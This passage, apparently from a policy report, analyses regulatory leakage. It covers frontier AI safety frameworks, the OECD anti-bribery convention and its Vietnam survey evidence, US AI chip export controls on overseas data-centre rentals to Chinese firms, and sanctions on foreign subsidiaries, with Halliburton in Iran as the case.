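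Some critics object that the framework's exemption for open-weight models covers the models that most worry U.S. officials, the increasingly capable releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Ending the exemption would have little effect on those models, since the framework is voluntary and their developers could ignore it. It would matter more for American open-weight developers, which now have fewer steps to complete than competitors with closed models.

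People who otherwise disagree complained about the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, said that a safety rulebook cannot work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, feared a "de facto licensing regime" run in secret.

### Whom other frontier AI rules cover

State laws cover some of the developers that the federal framework does not. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has similar thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law exempts open-weight models. Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't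 have to let the government test a model before release.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create a civilian-led federal system. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan. The November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is voluntary and commits only its signatories. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not.

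| | Whom it covers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 framework | Developers of leading closed models that choose to take part | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above a computing threshold, with heavier duties above a revenue threshold | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers above similar thresholds | Yes, from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers under federal oversight | Only if Congress passes it |
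| Paris Call | Governments and companies that sign | No |

Like the EU's compute threshold, the state compute thresholds leave out capable models trained with less computing power. The revenue test is harder to avoid because SB 53 includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company cannot escape the heavier duties just by training its models in a small subsidiary.

### Has any developer changed its conduct?

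None of these accounts of the August framework names a developer that published a model's weights to avoid testing. A developer would have little reason to do so, since it can decline to take part. The state laws create a stronger incentive to avoid the rules, but a model just below a threshold is weak evidence of avoidance unless internal documents show that its developer had planned a larger model.

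Meta responded similarly to European rules. In 2024 it complained that European regulation was unpredictable. It then used the Llama 3.2 licence to withhold the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. Meta still trained those models and released them elsewhere, so it avoided European rules by giving up some European users rather than by moving its development work.

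Anthropic also changed its conduct under pressure. It offered to drop all but two of its military restrictions to keep the Pentagon's business, but lost that business because it would not drop those two.

Some open-weight developers may want to be covered by the framework. Nolan reports that they are unsure whether they can submit their models, and that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

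## The OECD convention against foreign bribery

In 1977 the United States became the first country to punish its own companies for bribing foreign officials. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) outlawed what many then saw as an ordinary cost of doing business abroad, according to *Toward an Interest Group Theory* (2019). Competitors from other countries could still pay bribes, and American companies complained that the law put them at a disadvantage. Similarly, Anthropic lost Pentagon work because of its limits, and other AI suppliers could take over that work.

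Congress kept the law but in 1988 told the president to negotiate similar rules with the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Thirty-four countries signed the resulting OECD Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997, and it took effect in 1999. Its 46 current members do not include Taiwan, China or Singapore, which are three of the five largest foreign investors in Vietnam.

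### Home-country prosecution and peer review

Each member must make it a crime under its own law to bribe a foreign official for a business advantage, even if the bribe takes place abroad. If a Japanese company bribes a Vietnamese official, Japan can prosecute the company. The convention puts this duty on home countries because governments whose officials take bribes often lack the means or the will to act.

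Enforcement is the weak point. A government that prosecutes its exporters may only hand their contracts to competitors, so it has a reason to pass the required law and then leave it unused. Davis (2023) adds that treaty duties to enforce often have several possible interpretations. After a decade, only ten original members besides the United States had completed a single foreign bribery case, according to Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*

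Members use peer review to put pressure on one another. Officials from other member countries examine a country's record and publish a report, which that country cannot block. Phase 1, from 1997, checked the wording of the new laws. Phase 2, from 2002, looked at whether countries were applying them. Phase 3, from 2010, turned to investigations and punishments. Reviewers complained, for example, that only one of 28 referrals to Australia's federal police had led to prosecutions. Phase 3 reports can also describe individual companies' cases in detail.

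The reviewers cannot impose penalties. Drago Kos, then chair of the OECD's bribery working group, said of its members that "we cannot literally force them to do anything" (quoted in Jensen and Malesky, 2017, *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*).

Members enforced 641 foreign bribery cases from 2010 to 2014, up from 259 from 2005 to 2009, according to *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026). A handful of countries accounted for most of this enforcement, and many members did little or nothing.

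### Foreign companies in Vietnam

Establishing whether companies paid fewer bribes is harder, because a company that fears prosecution has more reason both to stop paying bribes and to lie about them. To address this problem, the political scientists Jensen and Malesky used a survey technique called a list experiment in Vietnam, where companies from member and non-member countries compete.

The survey randomly gave each company one of two lists of things it might have done to speed up its registration. The shorter list had three harmless items, such as hiring a local law firm. The longer list added a fourth, paying an "informal charge", the usual Vietnamese euphemism for a bribe. Managers reported how many items applied to their company but not which ones, so answering "two" did not reveal whether the company had paid a bribe. The average was 1.629 items for the shorter list and 1.882 for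 the longer. Since the groups were otherwise alike, the difference of 0.253 implies that about 25% of the companies had paid a bribe.

A direct question would have been misleading because, after 2010, the share of companies from member countries that refused to answer such a question rose from about 26% to 33%. Refusals to answer the list question did not rise.

Seven annual surveys produced 10,064 responses from foreign companies. Jensen and Malesky focused on the 5,689 companies that arrived after 2005, whose managers were more likely to remember registering.

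| Home country | Paid a bribe, registered before 2010 | Paid a bribe, registered from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Convention member | 30% | About 22% |
| Non-member | 21% | Nearly 27% |

After adjusting for industry, size and other differences between companies, Jensen and Malesky estimated that bribery rose by 14.4 percentage points among companies from non-member countries and fell by about 5 points among those from member countries, a difference of 19.3 points.

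The rate fell by about 8 points in member countries that had enforced the law by investigating or punishing at least one company, and stayed about the same in the others.

Jensen and Malesky also compared companies from two member countries, Japan and South Korea, with companies from Taiwan and Singapore, which are not members. All four economies are rich and export-oriented, and Taiwan's dispute with China keeps it out of most international organisations regardless of its attitude to bribery. Companies from the member countries again did better, by about 21 points, although Japan and South Korea rarely enforced the law. Jensen and Malesky attribute this to fear for the companies' reputations.

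### How much of the rise was leakage?

The rise among non-members surprised Jensen and Malesky. Their method assumes that non-members' companies show what members' companies would have done without the tighter reviews. This is plausible, because Vietnam had recently joined the World Trade Organization and many observers thought that corruption was growing. If the assumption holds, bribery would have risen by 14.4 points among all foreign companies without the tighter reviews, and none of the rise among non-members was leakage.

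But non-members' companies may have bribed more because competitors bound by the convention had stopped. In that case the 14.4-point rise is leakage, and the convention reduced members' bribery rate by only about 5 points. Members' companies made up 59% of foreign investors, so in every 100 companies there would be about three fewer bribers from member countries and six more from elsewhere.

| | The rise would have happened anyway | The convention caused the whole rise |
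|---|---|---|
| Reduction in members' bribery due to the reviews | 19.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Increase in non-members' bribery due to the reviews | None | 14.4 points |
| Approximate leakage rate | 0 | 2 |

The true rate could be anywhere in this range. The Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* states that the increase was large enough to offset the reduction, but this assumes that the convention caused the increase.

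The survey has other weaknesses. Only about a quarter of the foreign companies responded. Most companies register once, so the study compares earlier arrivals with later ones rather than following the same companies over time. Bribery by companies from member countries may have fallen partly because those willing to bribe stopped coming. The survey also counts hiring a law firm as harmless, so it misses any bribe the firm paid. It has no figures from before 2010 on bribes to win government contracts, and it gives no clear result for them.

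### Why a competitor's bribe becomes worth more

*"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal model of how the convention could cause such a rise. In the model, companies decide whether to enter a foreign market, either honestly or by paying a bribe that guarantees access. Each company makes less profit as more enter, so its decision depends partly on how costly it thinks entry is for the others. Tighter enforcement raises the expected cost for bound companies, so fewer of them enter. Unbound companies then expect less competition and have more to gain from a bribe.

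Suppose the companies in a market share $12 million in profit equally, and an unbound company would have to spend $2.8 million to enter, including the bribe. If four companies are already there, a fifth would earn $2.4 million, so it stays out. If two bound companies then leave because of the convention, two unbound companies can bribe their way in and earn $3 million each.

Whether total bribery rises depends on which companies left. If both departing companies had paid bribes, the total stays the same. If one was honest, and left only because it could not be sure that its local staff would never pay, there is now one more briber. Total bribery rises when more unbound companies start paying than bound ones stop. This is most likely where bribes had been only slightly too expensive for many unbound companies.

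In the model, a company bound by the convention can also subcontract to an unbound one that pays the bribe. The convention forbids indirect bribes too, but they are easier to deny than direct ones.

Chapman and colleagues found some support for the model in the Vietnam surveys. After 2010, countries that enforced the convention accounted for a smaller share of new companies and capital, while non-members and weak enforcers accounted for a larger share. Companies from enforcing countries were also more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to Vietnamese businesses, so part of the fall in their direct bribery may have been a switch to indirect bribery. But the researchers had no data on which companies competed with each other, so they could not test the central claim directly.

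### A test across 195 countries

To test that claim, Crippa and colleagues took records of 1,445 alleged cross-border bribery cases from 2000 to 2019 and kept only the 658 that authorities outside the company's home country had pursued first. Including the others would have made a country that vigorously prosecuted its own companies look more corrupt than one that ignored their bribery.

The study compared members that had entered Phase 3 with all other countries, including members that had not yet entered it. Six years after a country entered Phase 3, its companies' cases had fallen by about one a year relative to the comparison group. The average before Phase 3 was 0.74 a year. A relative fall could mean that bound companies paid fewer bribes, that unbound companies paid more, or both.

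To separate the two, Crippa and colleagues used trade data to estimate how much bound companies competed with unbound ones in each foreign market. Where competition was low, unbound companies had little to gain from their rivals' restraint, so the researchers treated the whole relative fall as compliance. They assumed that compliance was the same in more competitive markets and attributed the rest of the fall there to leakage. The table gives their estimates as cases a year per 10,000 pairs of home and host countries.

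| Competition with unbound companies | Relative fall in cases | Compliance | Leakage | Leakage rate for an average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 7 | 3 | About 0.4 |
| High | 20 | 7 | 13 | About 1.9 |

The pattern fits the model well, but nobody observed the leakage directly. If bound companies cut back more in competitive markets, perhaps because they had paid more bribes there, the true leakage is smaller than the pattern suggests. Known cases are only a fraction of all bribery, and investigators may have changed which companies they pursued. The results held without the cases that US authorities or the bribed officials' own governments had pursued first, which makes it less likely that a change in investigators' targets explains the pattern.

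The test counts every member that has entered Phase 3 as bound, even if it never prosecutes anyone. In Vietnam, companies from members that never prosecute did not cut their bribery, so counting those members as bound may hide some of the convention's effect in countries that enforce it. It may also hide some leakage, since companies from members with weak enforcement can take business from companies that face a real risk of prosecution.

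### Where bound companies invest

Data on 3,871 companies' investment decisions from 2006 to 2011 show that companies bound by the convention were up to 27% more likely than unbound ones to invest in moderately corrupt countries, but 52% less likely to invest in extremely corrupt ones. There was no difference between the two groups in countries with little corruption.

A likely explanation is that a law at home gives managers a good excuse to refuse to pay bribes. This helps in countries where a company can also win business honestly. Where officials give the best opportunities only to companies that pay, a company that refuses has little reason to stay. In the most corrupt countries, the convention may therefore mainly change which companies pay bribes.

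### US enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in new FCPA investigations and enforcement, arguing that the law put American companies at a disadvantage. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, called this a major blow to the fight against foreign bribery, according to ISS Africa's *Is Trump giving US companies the green light on bribery?*

Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2025) found in *Making Bribery Profitable Again?* that companies with a history of FCPA investigations rose in value relative to others on the day of the order. According to *How Washington Is Weaponizing Anticorruption Law* (2026), the average company suspected or convicted of bribery had gained $6.5 billion in market value within weeks, far more than a typical FCPA penalty.

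University of Strathclyde's *What happens when corruption becomes profitable?* (2026) argues that all multinationals should have gained if the law mainly harmed competitiveness. This doesn't quite follow, because companies with a record of investigations probably do more business in corrupt countries, where any disadvantage from the law would be greatest. But investors' reaction suggests that they saw enforcement as a serious cost for these companies.

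The pause ended in June 2025, and prosecutors can again enforce the law. In March 2026, members of Congress introduced a bill that would give prosecutors more time to bring cases.

American enforcement also affects companies from non-member countries. The FCPA covers foreign companies with shares listed on an American exchange, and any foreign company that acts to further a bribe while in the United States. In 231 of the 1,445 cases that Crippa and colleagues recorded, US authorities acted first even though neither the company nor the official was American.

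Some scholars hoped these prosecutions would also push other governments to act. In 2011 Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman estimated that a US case against a foreign company raised the odds that its home country would start enforcing its own law more than twentyfold. Acorn and Allen repeated the analysis with ten more years of data and found an effect 80 to 85% smaller. When they included later cases as well as the first, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

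### Members that don't enforce and countries that don't join

Peer review seems to have changed companies' behaviour only once reviewers examined actual cases. Crippa and colleagues looked for a similar effect from Phase 2 and found none. Even after Phase 3, some members had little or no enforcement, and reviewers have no authority over countries that have not joined.

Both Chapman and colleagues and Crippa and colleagues recommend bringing in more countries and making sure members enforce the rules. The convention has gained twelve members since 1997, most recently Romania and Croatia in 2023. But a new member narrows the gap only if its companies face a real risk of punishment. Governments whose companies profit from the gap also have little reason to join, and Taiwan may find it hard to join even if it wants to.

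The host country can bind every company in its market, wherever it is based. Vietnam already outlaws the payments that Jensen and Malesky asked about, and if it reliably punished them, a Taiwanese company would gain no advantage over a Japanese one. Authorities in the country where the bribe took place were the first to act in 307 of the 1,445 cases. But these authorities work for the same government as the officials who take the bribes, which is one reason the convention relies on home countries.

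## AI chip controls and overseas data centers

American export controls on AI chips are national security rules that limit access to computing power. They don't require anyone to test a model or make it safer. But they affect who can train advanced models, because training one takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and American companies design most of the best chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, wants to keep China and other rivals from training models that could support their armed forces and intelligence services.

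Under the controls, companies that sell chips or pass them on need a licence for restricted transactions. The controls target Chinese AI developers, which the United States cannot regulate directly. A developer that can't buy a chip can rent time on one in another country, and until November 2026 the controls did little to stop this.

### From shipments to subsidiaries

BIS began in October 2022 by requiring licences to ship the most powerful chips to China. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could still buy them for use there. Nvidia, the leading supplier, designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, whose slower chip-to-chip connections kept them just within the limits.

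A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed both gaps. It set performance limits that were harder to design around, and it required sellers to get a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Sales to the Singapore subsidiary now needed a licence, as sales to its parent did.

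The government then tried twice to widen the controls and backed down both times. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different countries. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

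The second attempt was the affiliates rule of September 2025. It mainly concerned the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and organisations that sellers may not supply without a licence. Listed companies had been able to buy through subsidiaries that weren't on the list. The rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed ones held at least 50 percent, an ownership test like the one in sanctions law. BIS suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. It was due to apply again from November 10, 2026, unless BIS extended the suspension. The rule added little for advanced AI chips, because the headquarters test already covered the subsidiaries of Chinese companies whether or not the parent was on the list. It mattered more for other goods and for some joint ventures.

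In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls by agreeing to consider, case by case, sales to China of mid-range chips such as Nvidia's H200.

| Date | Change | Main gap that remained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for shipping advanced chips to China | Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies; chips just under the limits |
| October 2023 | Headquarters test for buyers; tighter performance limits | Computing that Chinese companies rent abroad |
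| January 2025 | Worldwide licences, never enforced | The same |
| September 2025 | Affiliates rule, suspended for a year from November 2025 | The same |
| November 2026 | Headquarters test for data centres' customers | Smaller rentals; chips made without US technology |

### Renting chips abroad

The 2023 test depended on where the chip buyer was headquartered and did not cover the buyer's customers. Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, runs facilities in Malaysia that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting on two more examples. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, gets business from ByteDance, and Digital Halo's data centre in Malaysia serves Alibaba. In Faisal's account, none of the three operators is Chinese, so the headquarters test would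 not have stopped them from buying chips.

The best-known supplier is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, it built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold their computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

The customers have more or less confirmed the practice. When the United States restricted such rentals in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that Chinese companies would all have less advanced computing power, no matter when they had started "leasing or building capacities outside of China" (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

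The timing also suggests migration. Faisal cites Bloomberg data showing that loans to data centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region grew from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion. But the growth coincided with a worldwide AI boom, and data centres in the region also serve customers with no connection to China. Alibaba sells cloud services to foreign companies and would want some computers near them even without chip controls.

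In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access through overseas data centres could make up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chan does not explain how the institute reached this forecast, which predates the new restrictions.

Even if the forecast was right, the one-third figure doesn't measure leakage, which is the share of the lost domestic computing power that companies replaced by renting abroad. Suppose Chinese companies have 300 units of computing power and rent 100 of them abroad. If they would have had 600 units at home without the controls, they lost 400 and replaced 100, so the leakage rate is one quarter. If they would have had only 400 at home, the rate is one half. Both rates would be lower if the companies would have rented some of the 100 units anyway. The actual rate is unknown because nobody has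 published a convincing estimate of how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Still, the evidence of substantial migration is much stronger here than for any of the other AI rules, because the companies had a clear motive, the suppliers are known and the customers say the loss of access hurts them.

### Rental and smuggling at Megaspeed

Reports about Megaspeed often confuse renting AI chips with smuggling them. When a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia. Smugglers take chips to China without a licence, which has been illegal since 2022.

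Megaspeed's rental business was probably lawful at the time. Separately, US officials suspect the company of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company's sites with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it also investigated Megaspeed for possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia.

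*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That total combines chips that may have stayed in Southeast Asia with any that went to China, so it does not measure smuggling, and it does not show how much computing time Chinese customers rented.

Chip smuggling and chip rental need different remedies. Smugglers break an existing rule, so catching them takes inspections, tracking and prosecutions. Companies that rented out chips were using a gap that the government could close only by changing the rule.

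### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the headquarters test to a data centre's customers. A seller needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. As in 2023, a customer is also covered if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule restricts these rentals without banning them.

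A large amount means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, or TPP. This figure measures a chip's theoretical peak speed:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × length in bits of the numbers processed

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by the numbers' length in bits makes the comparison fairer. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. A data centre therefore crosses the threshold with its 758th H200. It would take about 330 of the newer, faster B200s.

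A cluster at the threshold is fairly small. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which compute about as fast as H200s. The H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, more than two and a half times the threshold.

The limit also applies to the combined chips in "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay under it just by putting chips in different buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes linked data centers as facilities that share work and data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H200s to a Chinese developer count as 800 chips, which is over the limit.

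The duty to get a licence can also arise years after a sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting enough of them to a Chinese company, whoever makes that change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a larger foreign product does not remove the duty. Morrison Foerster notes that the usual exception to US export rules for foreign products with only a small share of American parts does not apply here.

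Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because BIS considers them less of a threat. ByteDance could apparently keep renting chips to choose its users' videos, but a data centre would need a licence to rent it enough chips to train a large language model. The same chips can do both jobs, so the data centre will have to know what its customer is running.

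### Licences for five more countries

Under the rule, sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement addresses smuggling as well as rental, because BIS can use the licence application to check the buyer before the chips leave.

According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are excluded from the five-country requirement if they submit monthly reports. The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in those countries. The customer test still applies to them, as it covers all data centres regardless of location or owner.

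| Who runs the data centre, and where | Customer | Does the new rule require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | A Malaysian bank | Yes, because of the country |
| American company in Malaysia | A Malaysian bank | No, but monthly reports are due |
| American company in Malaysia | A Chinese AI developer renting 1,000 H200s | Yes, because of the customer |
| French company in France | The same developer renting 1,000 H200s | Yes, because of the customer |
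| French company in France | The same developer renting 500 H200s, with no other Chinese customers | No |
| French company in France | A Chinese online shop renting 1,000 H200s to recommend products | No |

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made by foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC. Manufacturers must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise, and designers in countries that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Without this change, a company that lost its rented Nvidia chips would have had more reason to order chips of its own design.

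### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

In 2009 BIS advised that providing cloud computing power was not subject to its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, before the new rule, export controls did not bar data centres from serving customers in places where the chips could not be exported without a licence.

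The government seems to take a harsher view of some earlier deals. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. In May 2025 BIS had warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew that a data centre would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would be used in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

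That warning covered only particular uses, and the industry has the better argument on ordinary commercial rental. BIS describes the November restrictions as "new" and as a "logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not already cover the same deals. An operator that lied about where its chips were going, or knew that a model was for a weapons programme, has a much weaker case.

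The legality of past rentals will determine whether companies can face penalties for them or only have to change what they do now. It also affects how to describe the gap. If the rentals were lawful, Chinese developers moved their work to suppliers that the rule did not bind. If they were unlawful, some of the apparent migration was undetected lawbreaking.

BIS still holds that renting out computing power isn't an export, and the new rule attaches conditions to the chips instead. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 that would extend the export control law to remote access itself. The House has passed the bill.

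### Who wrote the rule, and who will enforce it

BIS normally drafts chip rules and then asks other departments for comments. BIS (2026) announced that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on technology policy at the State Department, called this unprecedented. He took the wording as proof that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end".

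That may overstate it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, citing two people familiar with the process, described Commerce as finishing the rule and suggested that publishing it could help the department answer its critics. But the departments had clearly disagreed. According to TechSpot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of blocking his department and others, which had spent months urging it to deal with Megaspeed and close gaps in the chip controls. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides. Commerce and the Justice Department responded with a joint statement listing the steps they had taken since 2024.

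A scandal helped end the delay. The week before the rule appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she was a spy. The government used a procedure that let it put the rule into force before taking public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

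The rental gap therefore lasted partly because officials disagreed about whether to close it. This delay resembles the inaction Buzbee describes, except that one office was clearly responsible and other departments thought it was too slow. That office will now decide the licence applications case by case, so it could make the rule strict or lenient without changing the text.

Enforcement will also be difficult because BIS can see a shipment at a border but can't easily see who is using a server in Johor or what for. The rule puts much of this work on sellers and data centres, which must investigate their customers' ownership, including indirect control from China. Faisal reports that if a foreign data centre can't or won't disclose its ownership, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. This gives sellers a strong reason to ask questions, but it won't expose a customer that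 gives false answers. More than two years passed between the start of the Megaspeed investigation and the new rule, even with on-site inspections and help from Singapore.

BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Without such pressure, Malaysia and Singapore would have limited reason to enforce the rule, because they did not write it and they gain from the data centre business.

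### Early effects and objections

Banks reacted within days. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that by late November four loans totaling $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The largest was a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause that makes the company responsible for complying with US export controls and could let lenders declare a default if it does not comply. Five lenders discussed pulling out of a $480 million loan to Aolani. No bank had cancelled a deal, but analysts at S&P Global Ratings expected operators and lenders to stay cautious even if the government withdrew the rule.

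The banks may do as much as BIS to enforce the rule. A data centre operator might hope that inspectors never visit, but it can't build without a loan, and lenders now want to know who rents the servers.

Chinese companies expect to lose computing power. Lau said the rule would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, and Alibaba warned that it could disrupt some of its plans for data centres abroad. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, but they were speaking to investors and had reason not to alarm them needlessly. China's government called the rule "economic coercion".

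The industry objects to how the rule works as well as to whom it hurts. Morrison Foerster advises companies to send BIS comments on the threshold and on how the rule combines linked sites, and suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Bankers told Bloomberg that uncertainty alone would delay deals. A company with several sites may not know whether BIS will treat them as one, which could determine whether it needs a licence.

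Opponents of tight controls also argue that the controls push China to make its own chips. Before he resigned, Huang had lobbied Trump to let Nvidia sell some chips directly to China, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run. That would be a serious loss for the United States, in both sales and influence. But China has been trying to replace American chips since at least 2022, and while its own supply remains short, losing rented chips leaves its developers with less computing power. The argument against the rule is therefore stronger when considering the next ten years than the next two.

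Nvidia has become stricter than the law requires. It told Chan that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, although the administration had approved some sales.

### What remains outside

Rentals below the threshold need no licence under the customer test. This allows for use by universities, small companies and ordinary business software, which the government has little reason to restrict. It also allows some AI development, since a developer can do useful research, adapt an existing model or run a finished one with fewer than 758 H200s.

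The rule covers exports to overseas data centres, so it does not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese company that rents computing power from an American data centre would be using chips that were never exported. The government may worry less about this because American agencies can inspect that data centre and serve it with court orders. Lawler's bill could close the gap if it covers remote access from abroad to computers in the United States.

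Chips made without US technology are harder to control. American law covers many chips made abroad because their manufacturers use American software or equipment, but it is hard to enforce against a Chinese factory that supplies a Chinese customer. In September 2026, Alibaba announced the Zhenwu V900, which it called the most powerful AI chip in China. If developers replace rented Nvidia chips with chips like this one, the restricted training will continue, at a scale that depends on how many China can make.

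The controls also apply to computing power rather than to the models it produces. The 2025 framework required a licence for the trained parameters of some advanced closed models, but the November rule removed that requirement. A Chinese company that can't rent enough chips to train a model may still download an open-weight one.

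## Foreign subsidiaries under US sanctions and swaps rules

An American company's foreign subsidiary is usually a separate legal person under another country's law, so a US rule can bind the parent but not the subsidiary. The headquarters test for AI chips addresses this problem for Chinese buyers. The same problem arose earlier for American companies under the US sanctions on Iran and the derivatives rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Both sets of rules at first excluded subsidiaries that met certain conditions, and companies could meet those conditions without giving up the business.

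### Halliburton's subsidiary in Iran

President Clinton imposed a broad trade embargo on Iran in May 1995. The embargo rules in the Code of Federal Regulations bind any "United States person, wherever located", which includes an American engineer working in Dubai but not an American-owned Dubai company. An American parent company could not direct or assist its subsidiary's Iranian business, so the subsidiary had to run that business independently.

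Halliburton, a Texas oilfield services company, had a subsidiary that did this. Williams (2007), Halliburton's corporate secretary, told a Senate subcommittee in *Halliburton Testimony* that Halliburton Products and Services Limited had been a Cayman Islands company since 1974 and had registered in Dubai in 1978. It had about 133 employees, and none of its staff or directors were US citizens or permanent residents. Williams said local managers and the subsidiary's board made the decisions. Three law firms had advised in 1995 that the embargo did not cover such companies.

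Williams gave no revenue figure, but an opening statement at the same Senate Commerce Committee hearing cited a 2004 *60 Minutes* report that the subsidiary had done "hundreds of millions of dollars" of business in Iran. Given the size of the subsidiary's staff, that was presumably a total over several years.

The subsidiary existed long before the embargo, which suggests that it was continuing its own business rather than taking over work from its Texas parent. However, Williams did not say whether the parent transferred any contracts to it after May 1995.

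Halliburton ended its business in Iran before Congress closed the gap. In July 2004 it disclosed a subpoena about the subsidiary's work there. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the following January its chief executive, Dave Lesar, announced that the company would leave Iran once its existing contracts ended, because the business environment was "not conducive to our overall strategy". Halliburton (2007) announced in April 2007 that it had finished the last contracts, and maintained that the work had been legal.

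Williams argued that such withdrawals barely reduced the work done in Iran, because international competitors took it over. Two of the largest, Schlumberger and Weatherford, had said they would keep working in countries under US sanctions. If they took all of Halliburton's contracts, the leakage rate from its withdrawal would be one. But Williams gave no figures, and her company had an interest in looser sanctions.

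### Section 218 and the ownership test

Congress extended the embargo to foreign subsidiaries in August 2012, through section 218 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, implemented the section that December by amending its *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012).

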